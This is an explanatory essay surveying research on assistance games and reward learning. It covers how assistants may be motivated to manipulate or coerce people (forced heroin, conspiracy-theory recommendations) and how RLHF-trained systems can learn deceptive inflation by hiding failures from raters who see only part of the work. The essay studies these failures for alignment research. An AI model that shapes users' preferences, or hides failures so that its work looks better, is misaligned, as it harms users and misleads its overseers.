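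Jessica Taylor, who took part in the same discussion, tested the disagreement on another of Armstrong's examples, an assistant that could force heroin on someone. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the person likes heroin (worth 5 to them) and a 60 per cent chance that they dislike it (worth −5). Whether or not they receive the drug, they will report their preference correctly 80 per cent of the time. Giving the drug has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. Withholding it has a value of 0 and yields the same information, so the assistant withholds it.

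The result changes if the assistant uses one model to predict what people will say and another to interpret it. Suppose it correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it, but still interprets such statements as 80 per cent reliable. The assistant can foresee that its belief will rise from 0.40 to 0.32/0.44, or 0.73. The drug is worth about 2.3 under that later belief, so the assistant administers it. Taylor thought Armstrong had this design in mind, and objected that nobody had advocated it. Christiano likewise saw no reason to keep two inconsistent models.

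Armstrong denied that this was the point. The predictions and the interpretation can agree if the preferences are complicated enough. People might dislike heroin in general but like it whenever someone has forced it on them, or whenever an unrelated event occurs that always accompanies the forcing. A person with those preferences would be perfectly rational and behave exactly as the model predicts.

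Christiano's claim holds for an assistant with a single consistent model and fixed preferences, and the later proof that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable supports it. It also shows designers why to avoid specifying the update directly, as both the child's rule and the simple rule about finished cups do. But the argument shows only that the assistant won't steer its own belief, not that the belief is about anything the person would recognise as their goal. An assistant that is certain people like being forced to take heroin doesn't need to rig anything, because forcing the drug on them already serves its goal.

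Armstrong's examples show that a wrong model can lead an assistant to favour coercion, though not that it must. If someone at gunpoint says they are happy, an assistant that treats the statement as an accurate measurement will rate threatening them very highly, whereas one that treats it as a choice can infer only that the person prefers saying the words to being shot. Similarly, if someone asks for more heroin after a forced dose, the request shows that they now prefer more to none, but not that they prefer this situation to having been left alone. To learn whether they would rather have been left alone, the assistant has to rely on its prior or on other behaviour, such as people's efforts to escape.

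More data may not correct the model. Taylor pointed out that people who like apples behave identically to people who dislike them but irrationally act as if they liked them, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish the two. Christiano agreed that specifying how behaviour relates to preferences is very difficult and doubted that anyone would manage it, but regarded this as a direct objection to inverse reinforcement learning, separate from any motive to manipulate. Another commenter reported that Hadfield-Menell knew of the problem and planned to have the assistant infer people's psychology together with their goals.

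### Manipulative actions in an assistance game

*When the AI closes a door, it opens a window* (Armstrong, 2017) returned to the argument a year later with a milder example. A person sits in a room with the window shut, and values a shut window at 2 and an open one at 1. The assistant can suggest either, or it can first suggest something to look at. A video about mountain climbing would make the person long for fresh air and value the open window at 4. An article about local pollution would frighten them into valuing the shut window at 3.

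An assistant that can guess these numbers gets the highest expected reward by suggesting the video. The person then opens the window and is glad they did. If the assistant had suggested the article, they would have kept the window shut and been glad of that, so we can't tell from their approval afterwards whether the assistant discovered what they wanted or caused them to want it.

According to Armstrong, people such as Jan Leike and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tended not to see this as a major problem. One objection was that the assistant should look for the true value of an open window and notice that the video merely distorts it. Armstrong answered that the world after the video differs from the world before it in countless small ways, and the assistant has no built-in reason to treat "open window" as the same outcome in both. The assistant is supposed to learn, among other things, that only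 the window matters, even though people find this obvious.

The other objection was that an assistant seeking the truth shouldn't interfere with the feedback it relies on. Here Armstrong challenged a basic assumption of assistance games, that the person knows a complete reward function and the assistant only has to find it. If people don't have one, every theory of how they express it is wrong, and the assistant has to choose among wrong theories. Under one, people never make mistakes, so the video really makes an open window worth 4. Under another, their behaviour around windows reveals nothing. Designers want the assistant to choose a third, under which the video introduces a bias, but it can't identify that theory from the behaviour alone.

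Armstrong's preferred assistant would give priority to people's views about how their preferences ought to form. Armstrong doesn't rule out that it could learn these views by watching enough behaviour, but wants examples or a proof before relying on that. The alternative is to build the views in explicitly, which Armstrong admits isn't properly defined.

The example depends on putting the 4 and the 2 on one scale. Someone who opens the window after watching the video shows that they now prefer it open, but not that they are better off than they were an hour earlier with it shut. That comparison comes from the assistant's assumptions. The example therefore shows that the rules of an assistance game allow assumptions under which manipulation scores higher, though not how often a designer would choose them. In Armstrong's example, the video also changes the person's values permanently, which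 breaks the game's rule that the goal stays fixed and raises the separate question of goals that really change.

An assistant can also infer the wrong goal without planning to manipulate anyone. In *CIRL Wireheading*, an example developed with Victoria Krakovna, an agent moves between two states. It sees its supervisor's actions correctly in one state, but its observations are faulty in the other, which the supervisor dislikes. When the supervisor tries to leave the second state, the agent sees an action that looks like a wish to stay. It concludes that the supervisor wants to be there and keeps returning.

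The supervisor can't correct the mistake from the first state, because none of their actions there would lead to the second state and so reveal how much they dislike it. Requiring several independent sources of evidence would help somewhat, but a group of faulty states could support the same false conclusion. As Christiano would predict, the agent had no motive to seek out the fault, but once it has misread the supervisor, it has a strong reason to stay in the faulty state. In the comments, a reader preferred a version in which the agent sees correctly and the human acts against their own wishes, and the author accepted that drugs or propaganda could have much the same effect.

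An assistant that still needs information has a reason to leave people alone. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* considers several people who each have their own assistant, where an assistant might interfere with people other than its own principal. The paper proposes that every assistant assume that people want similar things. Other people's behaviour then becomes evidence about its own principal's goal, and interfering would spoil that evidence, because an assistant that can make someone do anything can't learn what they want from what they do.

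## What should the assistant infer if it can change what the person wants?

Suppose an assistant has served tea every morning for a month to a person who used to ask for coffee, and the person now chooses tea unprompted. They may have preferred tea all along and only needed to taste a decent cup, or the daily tea may have changed their preference. The records would be the same in both cases, but the right drink for the first morning depends on which explanation is true. If the person discovered a fixed preference, coffee was wrong from the start and the assistant should have offered tea sooner. If their preference changed, coffee was right at the time, and the assistant has replaced one want with another.

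Suppose each cup of tea has a one in ten chance of making a person who wants coffee want tea instead, and the assistant pours tea every morning without seeing the response. Its belief that the person wants tea today should rise from 0.60 to 0.64 after one morning, 0.86 after ten and 0.98 after thirty. This rise is justified because the pouring affects what the person wants. But its belief that they wanted tea at the start should stay at 0.60. If each cup instead had a one in ten chance of showing a coffee drinker that they had always preferred tea, the assistant would expect exactly the same requests.

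People's choices also shift when no assistant is involved. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When a comparison was repeated, people changed their answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. Nearly half the participants fell into groups that tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone.

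### A person who is still finding out

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study the case of discovery. A person faces several options, each with a fixed average reward that they don't know. In each round, the person asks for an option and the assistant picks one, which may be different. The person then experiences the reward, but the assistant never sees it. The aim is to keep regret low:

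Regret = Σ (average reward of the best option − average reward of the option picked)

The assistant's picks determine what the person can learn, and therefore what their later requests can reveal.

An assistant can easily help someone who already knows what they like, even if they sometimes ask for the wrong thing. It can pick whatever they have asked for most often, and the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds they continue. Someone still learning what they like can't do that well, because even the best learner's regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

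The same rule can fail badly with a learner. Suppose the person knows that coffee pleases them half the time but has never tried tea, which would please them 70 per cent of the time. They ask for tea, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the first cup disappoints them. If it does, and they always ask for the drink with the better record, they will ask for coffee every morning after that. An assistant that serves the most requested drink, and follows the latest request when there is a tie, will then serve coffee for good. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and assistant like these can get stuck on the worse option forever.

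This person would have got stuck without help too. But someone who still asked for tea one morning in ten, out of curiosity, would eventually have discovered that they liked it. Once the evidence strongly favours coffee, the assistant treats those requests as mistakes and serves coffee, so the person never learns that they like tea.

The assistant can avoid this by occasionally serving every drink, less and less often over time, and otherwise serving the one the person requests most. Chan and colleagues prove that this eventually leads to the best option if the person most often asks for whichever drink has the best record so far.

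They also show that people who choose well by themselves aren't always the easiest to help. Suppose every reward is either good or bad, and a person repeats their last choice after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. Without help, this person keeps returning to poor options. But the assistant can work out from each request whether the last result was good or bad, so it can do as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. More generally, if there are N options and the assistant picks a wrong one with probability at most f, the person's requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits of information about which is best. With four options and an error rate of 10 per cent, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

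Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds. They trained one assistant for each way of learning, and another on the assumption that the person already knew the best option and only sometimes chose a different one by mistake. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant with the right model | Assistant that assumes the person already knows |
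|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learner (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed the person already knew what they wanted did worse than no assistant in four of the five cases. Knowing that the person is still learning isn't always enough either. An assistant trained for Thompson sampling left the person in the first row worse off by 2.18. When the researchers changed the rules so that the assistant had to choose between acting and letting the person act, it first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what they chose, and finally used what it had seen. It didn't try options first if its model assumed that the person already knew what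 they wanted.

In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan considers the main result to be the proof that a pair can get stuck, and calls the advantage of informative choices fairly obvious. Chan also worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting and regrets that the paper used no human data. Because the network was trained by brute force, the paper also did not address how a designer should build human learning into a practical method.

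Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, address both of these gaps by estimating how people learn from recordings of them doing it. They use the noisily rational model, but let the person's understanding θ change with experience:

θ at the next step = f(initial θ, everything the person has seen and done so far)

A neural network learns f. The robot then plans actions that bring the person's θ closer to the truth while changing their commands as little as possible.

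The researchers trained the network on 12 people and tested the robot on 10 others, who used hand gestures to steer a robot arm around four targets. The arm had an unfamiliar sideways bias. When the robot was teaching, it exaggerated the bias at first so that people would notice it sooner. People's commands were significantly closer to optimal with teaching than without it (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001), but they didn't feel they had improved (p = 0.689) or understood the arm better (p = 0.299). The sample was small and each attempt lasted about a minute, so the study shows that this kind of teaching is possible but not how long its effects last.

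The arm's bias was a physical fact, so there was a correct answer to teach. In simulations, Tian and colleagues also let θ stand for the person's goal, such as which of three trays to put an object in. Only one tray had room, and the robot used this information to steer the person towards wanting that one. The researchers assume here that the robot's choice of goal is better than the person's. They add that the person's real goal could stay the same while only the choice of tray changes, but that a robot will often be unable to represent the difference. The same equations would work equally well for a robot that steered people towards whatever goal its designer preferred.

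### When the goal itself moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model goals that change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a set of states s, a set of actions a and a set of possible values of θ, each with its own reward function. A single transition function gives the probability of the next state of both the world and the person:

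T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each version of the person can judge every action, even one taken by a different version. A sober person, for instance, can have a view about what others should do when drunk. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version the person could become.

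In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, in which case he returns to his natural state.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Score from influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 10 × 10 = 100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories throughout, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores the other nine at 100 each, for a total of 800. Over H steps, influencing Bob scores 100H − 200 and doing nothing scores 10H, so influencing him scores higher whenever there are at least three steps. Natural Bob would have given the ten steps a total of −1,000, but his preferences count only at the first step. Carroll and colleagues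 argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run clicks use roughly this kind of scoring.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if the system first learns what he wants when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him that way. If he returns to his natural state by chance, it will ignore his objections and influence him again. Asking him again later doesn't necessarily help, because once Bob has been influenced, he will ask the system to continue.

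Following someone's initial preferences can also lead them to a life they no longer want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that scores everything by his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he scores every step at −10 once he is a poet.

### Eight ways to keep score

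Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in which version of the person does the scoring. The table shows how the system would treat Bob under each notion if he started out natural and the system ran for at least three steps.

| Notion | Who scores each step | What happens to Bob | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Influenced | Rewards turning people into versions that give higher scores |
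| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Influenced | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Left alone | Can lock in old preferences, or make the person miserable in pursuit of them |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been by then without the system | Left alone | Can't aim for better preferences than the person would have developed anyway, and can still cause harmful influence |
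| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Left alone | Forbids good influence too, and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Misses long-term costs, and can still reward influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Requires the designer to know which version is right |
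| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

A system maximizing final reward would influence Bob even if there were only one step, because influenced Bob would score that action at 100, while natural Bob would score inaction at only 10. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so flattery or a confident tone can improve the score by changing the rater.

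The myopic approach protects Bob because the drawbacks of converting him come immediately and the benefits come later. Clickbait, by contrast, gets a click immediately but reduces the reader's trust over time, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some reasons to influence people, but it also makes the system ignore harm that comes later.

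ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if

Expected reward of π according to θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing according to θ, for every θ

Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. In the kitchen, it could wash the cups, which both a tea drinker and a coffee drinker would welcome. It couldn't turn one into the other if either version would be worse off by its own standards.

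Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this analysis but object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, which always satisfies the condition. The worry is fair, but the second requirement rules out inaction whenever another policy is better for at least one version of the person and worse for none.

### Why behaviour can't settle the matter

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an assistant can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would let the assistant nudge Diana. But a rule based only on the scores and the transitions must give the same answer in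 both cases. Under five of the eight notions, the assistant leaves Diana alone for the same reason that it leaves Bob alone.

More observations wouldn't help, because the examples already assume that the designer knows the reward function of every version of the person and how each action changes that person. Even perfect behavioural data could only reproduce the table of this information, which is the same for Bob and Diana.

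The table omits facts that a critic could call important, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy. A designer could add them, but someone must still decide that a preference based on false beliefs has less authority, or that a tired person's objection counts for less than a rested person's. That decision can't be derived from observed behaviour. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a designer could list every such fact for a system that must handle hobbies, politics and everything else people talk about.

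Another suggestion is to treat θ as part of the state and use one reward function that depends on it. If that function always uses the current θ, the result is real-time scoring, under which the assistant converts Bob. If it can use a different θ, the designer still has to choose which one.

Adjusting the scores does not settle whether the assistant should influence Bob. If natural Bob objects so strongly to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could lower his score for the first step from −100 to below −800, and influence would no longer be worthwhile over ten steps. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores until it was worthwhile again, and natural Bob could lower his further, without end. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which philosophers and economists dispute.

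### Which version should have authority?

The case for following a person's initial preferences is strongest when the person has asked the assistant to hold them to those preferences. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food.

The objection to relying on earlier preferences is that people outgrow them, sometimes for the better. Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, initially approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A defender could give earlier preferences authority only when they are deliberate commitments like Alice's, which would leave Charlie free to change. But Alice might have a good reason to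 cancel her commitment, such as improved health, so she would need an agreed way to do so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants can make a similar mistake by treating the preferences they currently infer as fixed.

Final preferences have the advantage of hindsight, because people often understand what they wanted only after they have seen the results. But an assistant can shape the preferences a person will use to judge it. Alice's assistant could soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly, and she would then be truly satisfied with its work.

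Kanwal and Tran keep the appeal to hindsight but use it as a limit on the assistant instead of a target. They would allow only policies that satisfy

D(what happened; θ_T) ≤ ε

where θ_T is the person's final state, D measures how much they would then prefer a readily available alternative, and ε is the most regret the designer will tolerate. This wouldn't protect Bob by itself, because influenced Bob has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran also limit how much conflict there may be between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. But a committed conspiracy theorist may have no such conflict. The protection would have to come from their further aim of limiting manipulation and false beliefs, and that requires a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

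The assistant could infer the person's counterfactual preferences, which are those the person would have had without the assistant. This applies the default policy from the discussion of riggable learning to a goal that changes over time, and the assistant can't alter these preferences. But the way a person develops naturally isn't right just because it is natural. A pupil left alone might never come to enjoy mathematics, and changing that is part of a teacher's job. Following counterfactual preferences can also lead to bad influence, since Derek would want to be a poet even if the system didn't exist.

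A supporter can reply that this approach at least stops the assistant from shaping the preferences by which it is judged. It can be hard to say what would have happened without the system, but Carroll and colleagues treat this as a reason to be more cautious about influence. The approach seems better suited to an assistant that makes drinks than to a tutor or a therapist, whose clients want to change.

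Endorsed preferences are those a person would approve of under better conditions. Philosophers have described a judge who is fully informed, impartial and calm, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can reach these conditions, so the designer can't observe what a person would prefer under them and has to guess.

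A more modest version would be to ask people in advance which kinds of change they would accept. Someone might welcome being persuaded by evidence but not by flattery. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one θ to another. Kanwal and Tran base their limits on such preferences. But an assistant that can change what people want may also be able to change which changes they accept, so it is again unclear whose answer counts.

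Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best policy will work everywhere, but they don't conclude that designers should give up. People have no theory of how to help friends whose wishes change, but they usually do it acceptably. Designers could aim for the same standard, though they would need a way to recognise unacceptable influence.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers a working test for real conversations with chatbots. It distinguishes users who have genuinely refined their moral views from those the chatbot has led to adopt views that feel foreign to them. Signs of distortion include a user later saying that the view wasn't really theirs, or that they felt "talked into" it. The test also requires explicit evidence that the chatbot caused the shift, which excludes regrets with other causes.

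These criteria should avoid many false alarms, but they depend on people noticing the influence and objecting to it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compares a control group with people whose conversations pushed them towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements, and reports lasting changes. Someone who kept their new view and felt comfortable with it would show none of the signs of distortion, whether the chatbot had given them good reasons or manipulated them.

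## What if the person does not see everything the assistant does?

Even a person whose wishes never change can approve of something the assistant didn't do. Suppose the assistant serves tea in a lidded cup, and the person says thank you before tasting it. They thank the assistant with probability 0.9 if they think the cup holds the drink they want, and 0.3 if they think it holds the other one. If they know it is tea, their thanks raise the assistant's belief that they want tea from 0.60 to 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82.

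Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the person thinks the drink is coffee. Someone who wants tea then says thank you with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and someone who wants coffee does so with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The same thanks should now lower the assistant's probability that the person wants tea to 0.252/0.564, or about 0.45.

Let o be what the person saw, and B(s | o) the probability that they then take s to have happened. The likelihood of a response a is

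P(a | θ, o) = Σ P(a | θ, s) × B(s | o)

The sum covers everything the person might think had happened. What really happened affects the response only through o, so an assistant that uses its own record of events in place of the person's view uses the wrong likelihoods.

### An assistance game with partial views

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, add partial views to the game in which person and assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. Their version keeps the states, actions and goal parameter. It adds a set of possible observations for each player, and the probability

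O(o^H, o^A | s′, a^H, a^A)

of what the person (H) and the assistant (A) each see once their actions have led to state s′. Both must choose their actions from what they themselves have seen and done. Because the assistant's action a^A appears in this probability, the assistant can affect what the person sees as well as what happens.

An action interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if the person could produce the second by blurring the first, without knowing the true state. Emmons and colleagues don't call this interference deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with less certainty.

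In simple cases, an assistant with the person's exact goal has no reason to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose it tries to install a program, which works half the time, and can choose whether to report the result. The person may then run an experiment, worth 1 if the program is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a report, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so they don't run it and get 0. With a report, they run it only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5, so the best assistant reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it sees nothing the person can't see and the person also acts optimally.

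### Reasons to withhold an observation

This changes when the assistant knows something it can't say. In one example, a person picks from a list of available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions will work with the person's other software, but it can communicate only by removing entries from the list. If it removes every version that won't work, any version the person chooses will work. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant removes entries.

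Hiding options limits how much a person can use their own knowledge to choose. In a simulated game, a person picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one of the numbers and the assistant may see the other. When the assistant sees its number for all five products, and the person always picks the visible product with the highest number they can see, showing everything gives an average value of 1.33. Hiding the two or three products that look worst to the assistant raises the average to 1.42, but hiding four brings it back to 1.33 because the person's knowledge then goes unused. In the simulations, when the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average.

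The assistant may also interfere to make the person's next choice more revealing. Suppose a person must pick one of two computers for a job. They have a strong preference about whether a machine is built around graphics processors, and a weak preference between two brands of ordinary processor. Today both machines have ordinary processors, and getting the preferred brand is worth 1. Later the assistant will pick a machine for them, which is worth 10 if it is the type they prefer and 0 otherwise. At the start, the assistant gives each type an equal chance of being the one they prefer.

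| What happens today | Value today | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant describes both machines correctly, and the person picks their preferred brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant presents one machine as a graphics machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The person uses an agreed code, such as "left machine means graphics" | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The person says which type they prefer | 1 | 10 | 11 |

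The false description loses the person half a point today, since they get their preferred brand only by luck, but their choice now shows which type they want. The code does equally well without interference, though few people would give up their preferred machine to send a signal that nobody had requested. Telling the assistant which type they want works best, and Emmons and colleagues prove that the incentive to interfere disappears when both sides can communicate freely. They add that an assistant with many decisions to make can't keep asking.

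People's mistakes provide another reason. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. For a noisily rational person with β at 1, the average results are

Summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 3.93

Manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) = 3.86

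With the summary, the person compares an average of 4 with 0 and chooses wrongly 2 per cent of the time. With the manual, they almost never choose wrongly when the gap is 7, but do 27 per cent of the time when it is 1. The assistant therefore does slightly better by giving them the summary.

Emmons and colleagues explain that a manual is complicated and easy to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the length of the text. The result depends on β and on the noisily rational model's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. When β is 0.5, the manual gives the better result, 3.71 to 3.52, and in general a sufficiently unreliable person does at least as well with the full details. The paper includes no tests with people, so it doesn't show whether real mistakes follow this pattern.

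### Why free information can still hurt

A classic theorem holds that free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off, because they can always ignore it. Emmons and colleagues reconcile their results with this theorem by distinguishing single actions from whole policies. As a single action, removing a version from the list gives the person less information. But if the person knows that the assistant's policy is to remove exactly the versions that won't work, they can infer that the remaining ones will, which they could not have learned from the full list.

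They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the level of its whole policy. If an optimal assistant did interfere in this sense, one could replace its policy with a more informative one that had the same effects on the world, and have the person respond to a blurred version of what they now saw. The pair would do exactly as well as before. Garber and colleagues have a matching result for the off-switch game with partial views, where more information never lowers the best shared payoff.

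The proof assumes that the person can blur information at will and follow a plan made for both players. A noisily rational person can't keep extra details from affecting their mistakes. In the computer example, the theorem holds only because the person could use the code. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that an assistant serving real people would sometimes do better by withholding information. The definition of interference is also broader than the ordinary one. Under this definition, an assistant that knows a door is locked interferes by not trying the handle, because trying it would have shown the person that the door was locked.

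### Raters who see part of the work

Unlike the assistant in these games, a system trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises whatever reward function fits people's ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what such a system learns when raters see only part of what it did.

Let G(s) be the true total reward from a course of events s. A rater who sees o gives each possible s the probability B(s | o), and judges the work by its average value under those beliefs:

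V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

When a rater compares two pieces of work, their choice follows the noisily rational model, with V, the value each piece appears to have, in place of the true reward. If the learning method assumes that the rater saw everything, it treats this apparent value as the true one, and the system learns to maximise how good its work looks to the rater.

Let J(π) be the true average value of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its apparent value. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which raters overestimate the work, counting only overestimates, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy π with a truly optimal policy π*:

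- Deceptive inflation: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). Raters overestimate the work more, and it looks better to them.
- Overjustification: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). Raters underestimate the work less, but the work is worse.

For example, a doctoral student overjustifies if they spend the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

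If the truly optimal policy isn't the one that looks best, the trained policy must show at least one of these failures. J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻, and the trained policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal one but a lower J, so it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

In one of the paper's examples, a system has finished the first part of a task, worth 1, and may stop or attempt the second part. Success brings the total to 11, and failure lowers it to −4. The system can also attempt the second part in a way that keeps any failure out of the record. A hidden failure lowers the total to −5, because the rater dislikes concealment. If the record doesn't mention the second part, the rater can't tell whether the system stopped or hid a failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure in that case.

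| Chance of success | Rater's suspicion | What the system does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | Attempts openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Attempts, hiding failure | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stops | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Attempts openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Attempts, hiding failure | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When an attempt has a 50% chance of success, attempting it openly is best, but hiding failure looks best to the raters. This is deceptive inflation, and the raters overestimate the value of hiding by 1.5 on average. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound: a worse policy can look best only if the raters' error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value. Here the error favours hiding by 1.5, and hiding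 loses 0.5 in true value.

When success is unlikely, the system should stop. But the suspicious rater assumes that a record showing nothing hides a failure, so the system gets a better rating by openly attempting something that will probably fail, which is called overjustification.

Making raters more suspicious therefore only partly solves the problem. With an even chance of success, suspicion above 5/6 makes the open attempt look best, which is the correct result. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because hiding failure always looks better than stopping. A hidden failure leaves the same silent record as stopping, while a success is visible.

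### What correct modelling leaves open

Suppose a designer knew exactly what raters saw and believed. Enough comparisons would then reveal V(o) for every observation, up to a constant, but different true rewards can produce the same V. Lang and colleagues prove that a candidate reward total fits all the ratings exactly when it equals

G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the rater's beliefs after every observation, and it must be possible to build it up from rewards for individual states. The set of all such G′ is the ambiguity that remains.

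In the two-part task, a success looks the same to the rater whether or not the system would have hidden a failure. If the rater considers the two methods equally likely after a success, the ratings show only that successes are worth 11 on average. A learner could value a success at 1 with the open method and 21 with the concealing method, and still fit every rating. The system would then learn to use the concealing method, even though the designer had modelled the rater's view correctly.

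The ambiguity can also disappear. In another example, the rater can't distinguish stopping early from a success that the record doesn't show. Other records, which the rater can interpret with certainty, determine the value of stopping. The rating of the unclear record then shows the value of the unseen success.

Lang and colleagues tested both methods with simulated raters in four cases. The standard method chose a suboptimal policy every time. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of these to luck because ambiguity remained. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an inaccurate model of the world distorts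 the modelled beliefs, which in turn distort the learned reward.

Real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes their beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. In an early experiment, raters watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the learner knew about this mistake, it could attribute the praise to grasping, which is what the raters meant to praise. The ambiguity about what a rater values disappears if the rater's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to separate every combination of features that can occur.

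According to Lang and Forré, the designer doesn't need an exact model of the rater either. A broader model is enough if it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity itself. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

### Before approval counts as evidence

To interpret the thanks for the lidded cup, the assistant needs to know whether the person could see the drink. If they couldn't, it also needs to know what they assumed the drink was, which depends on what they think the assistant usually serves. If they were equally likely to assume it was tea or coffee, their thanks would leave the assistant's belief at 0.60.

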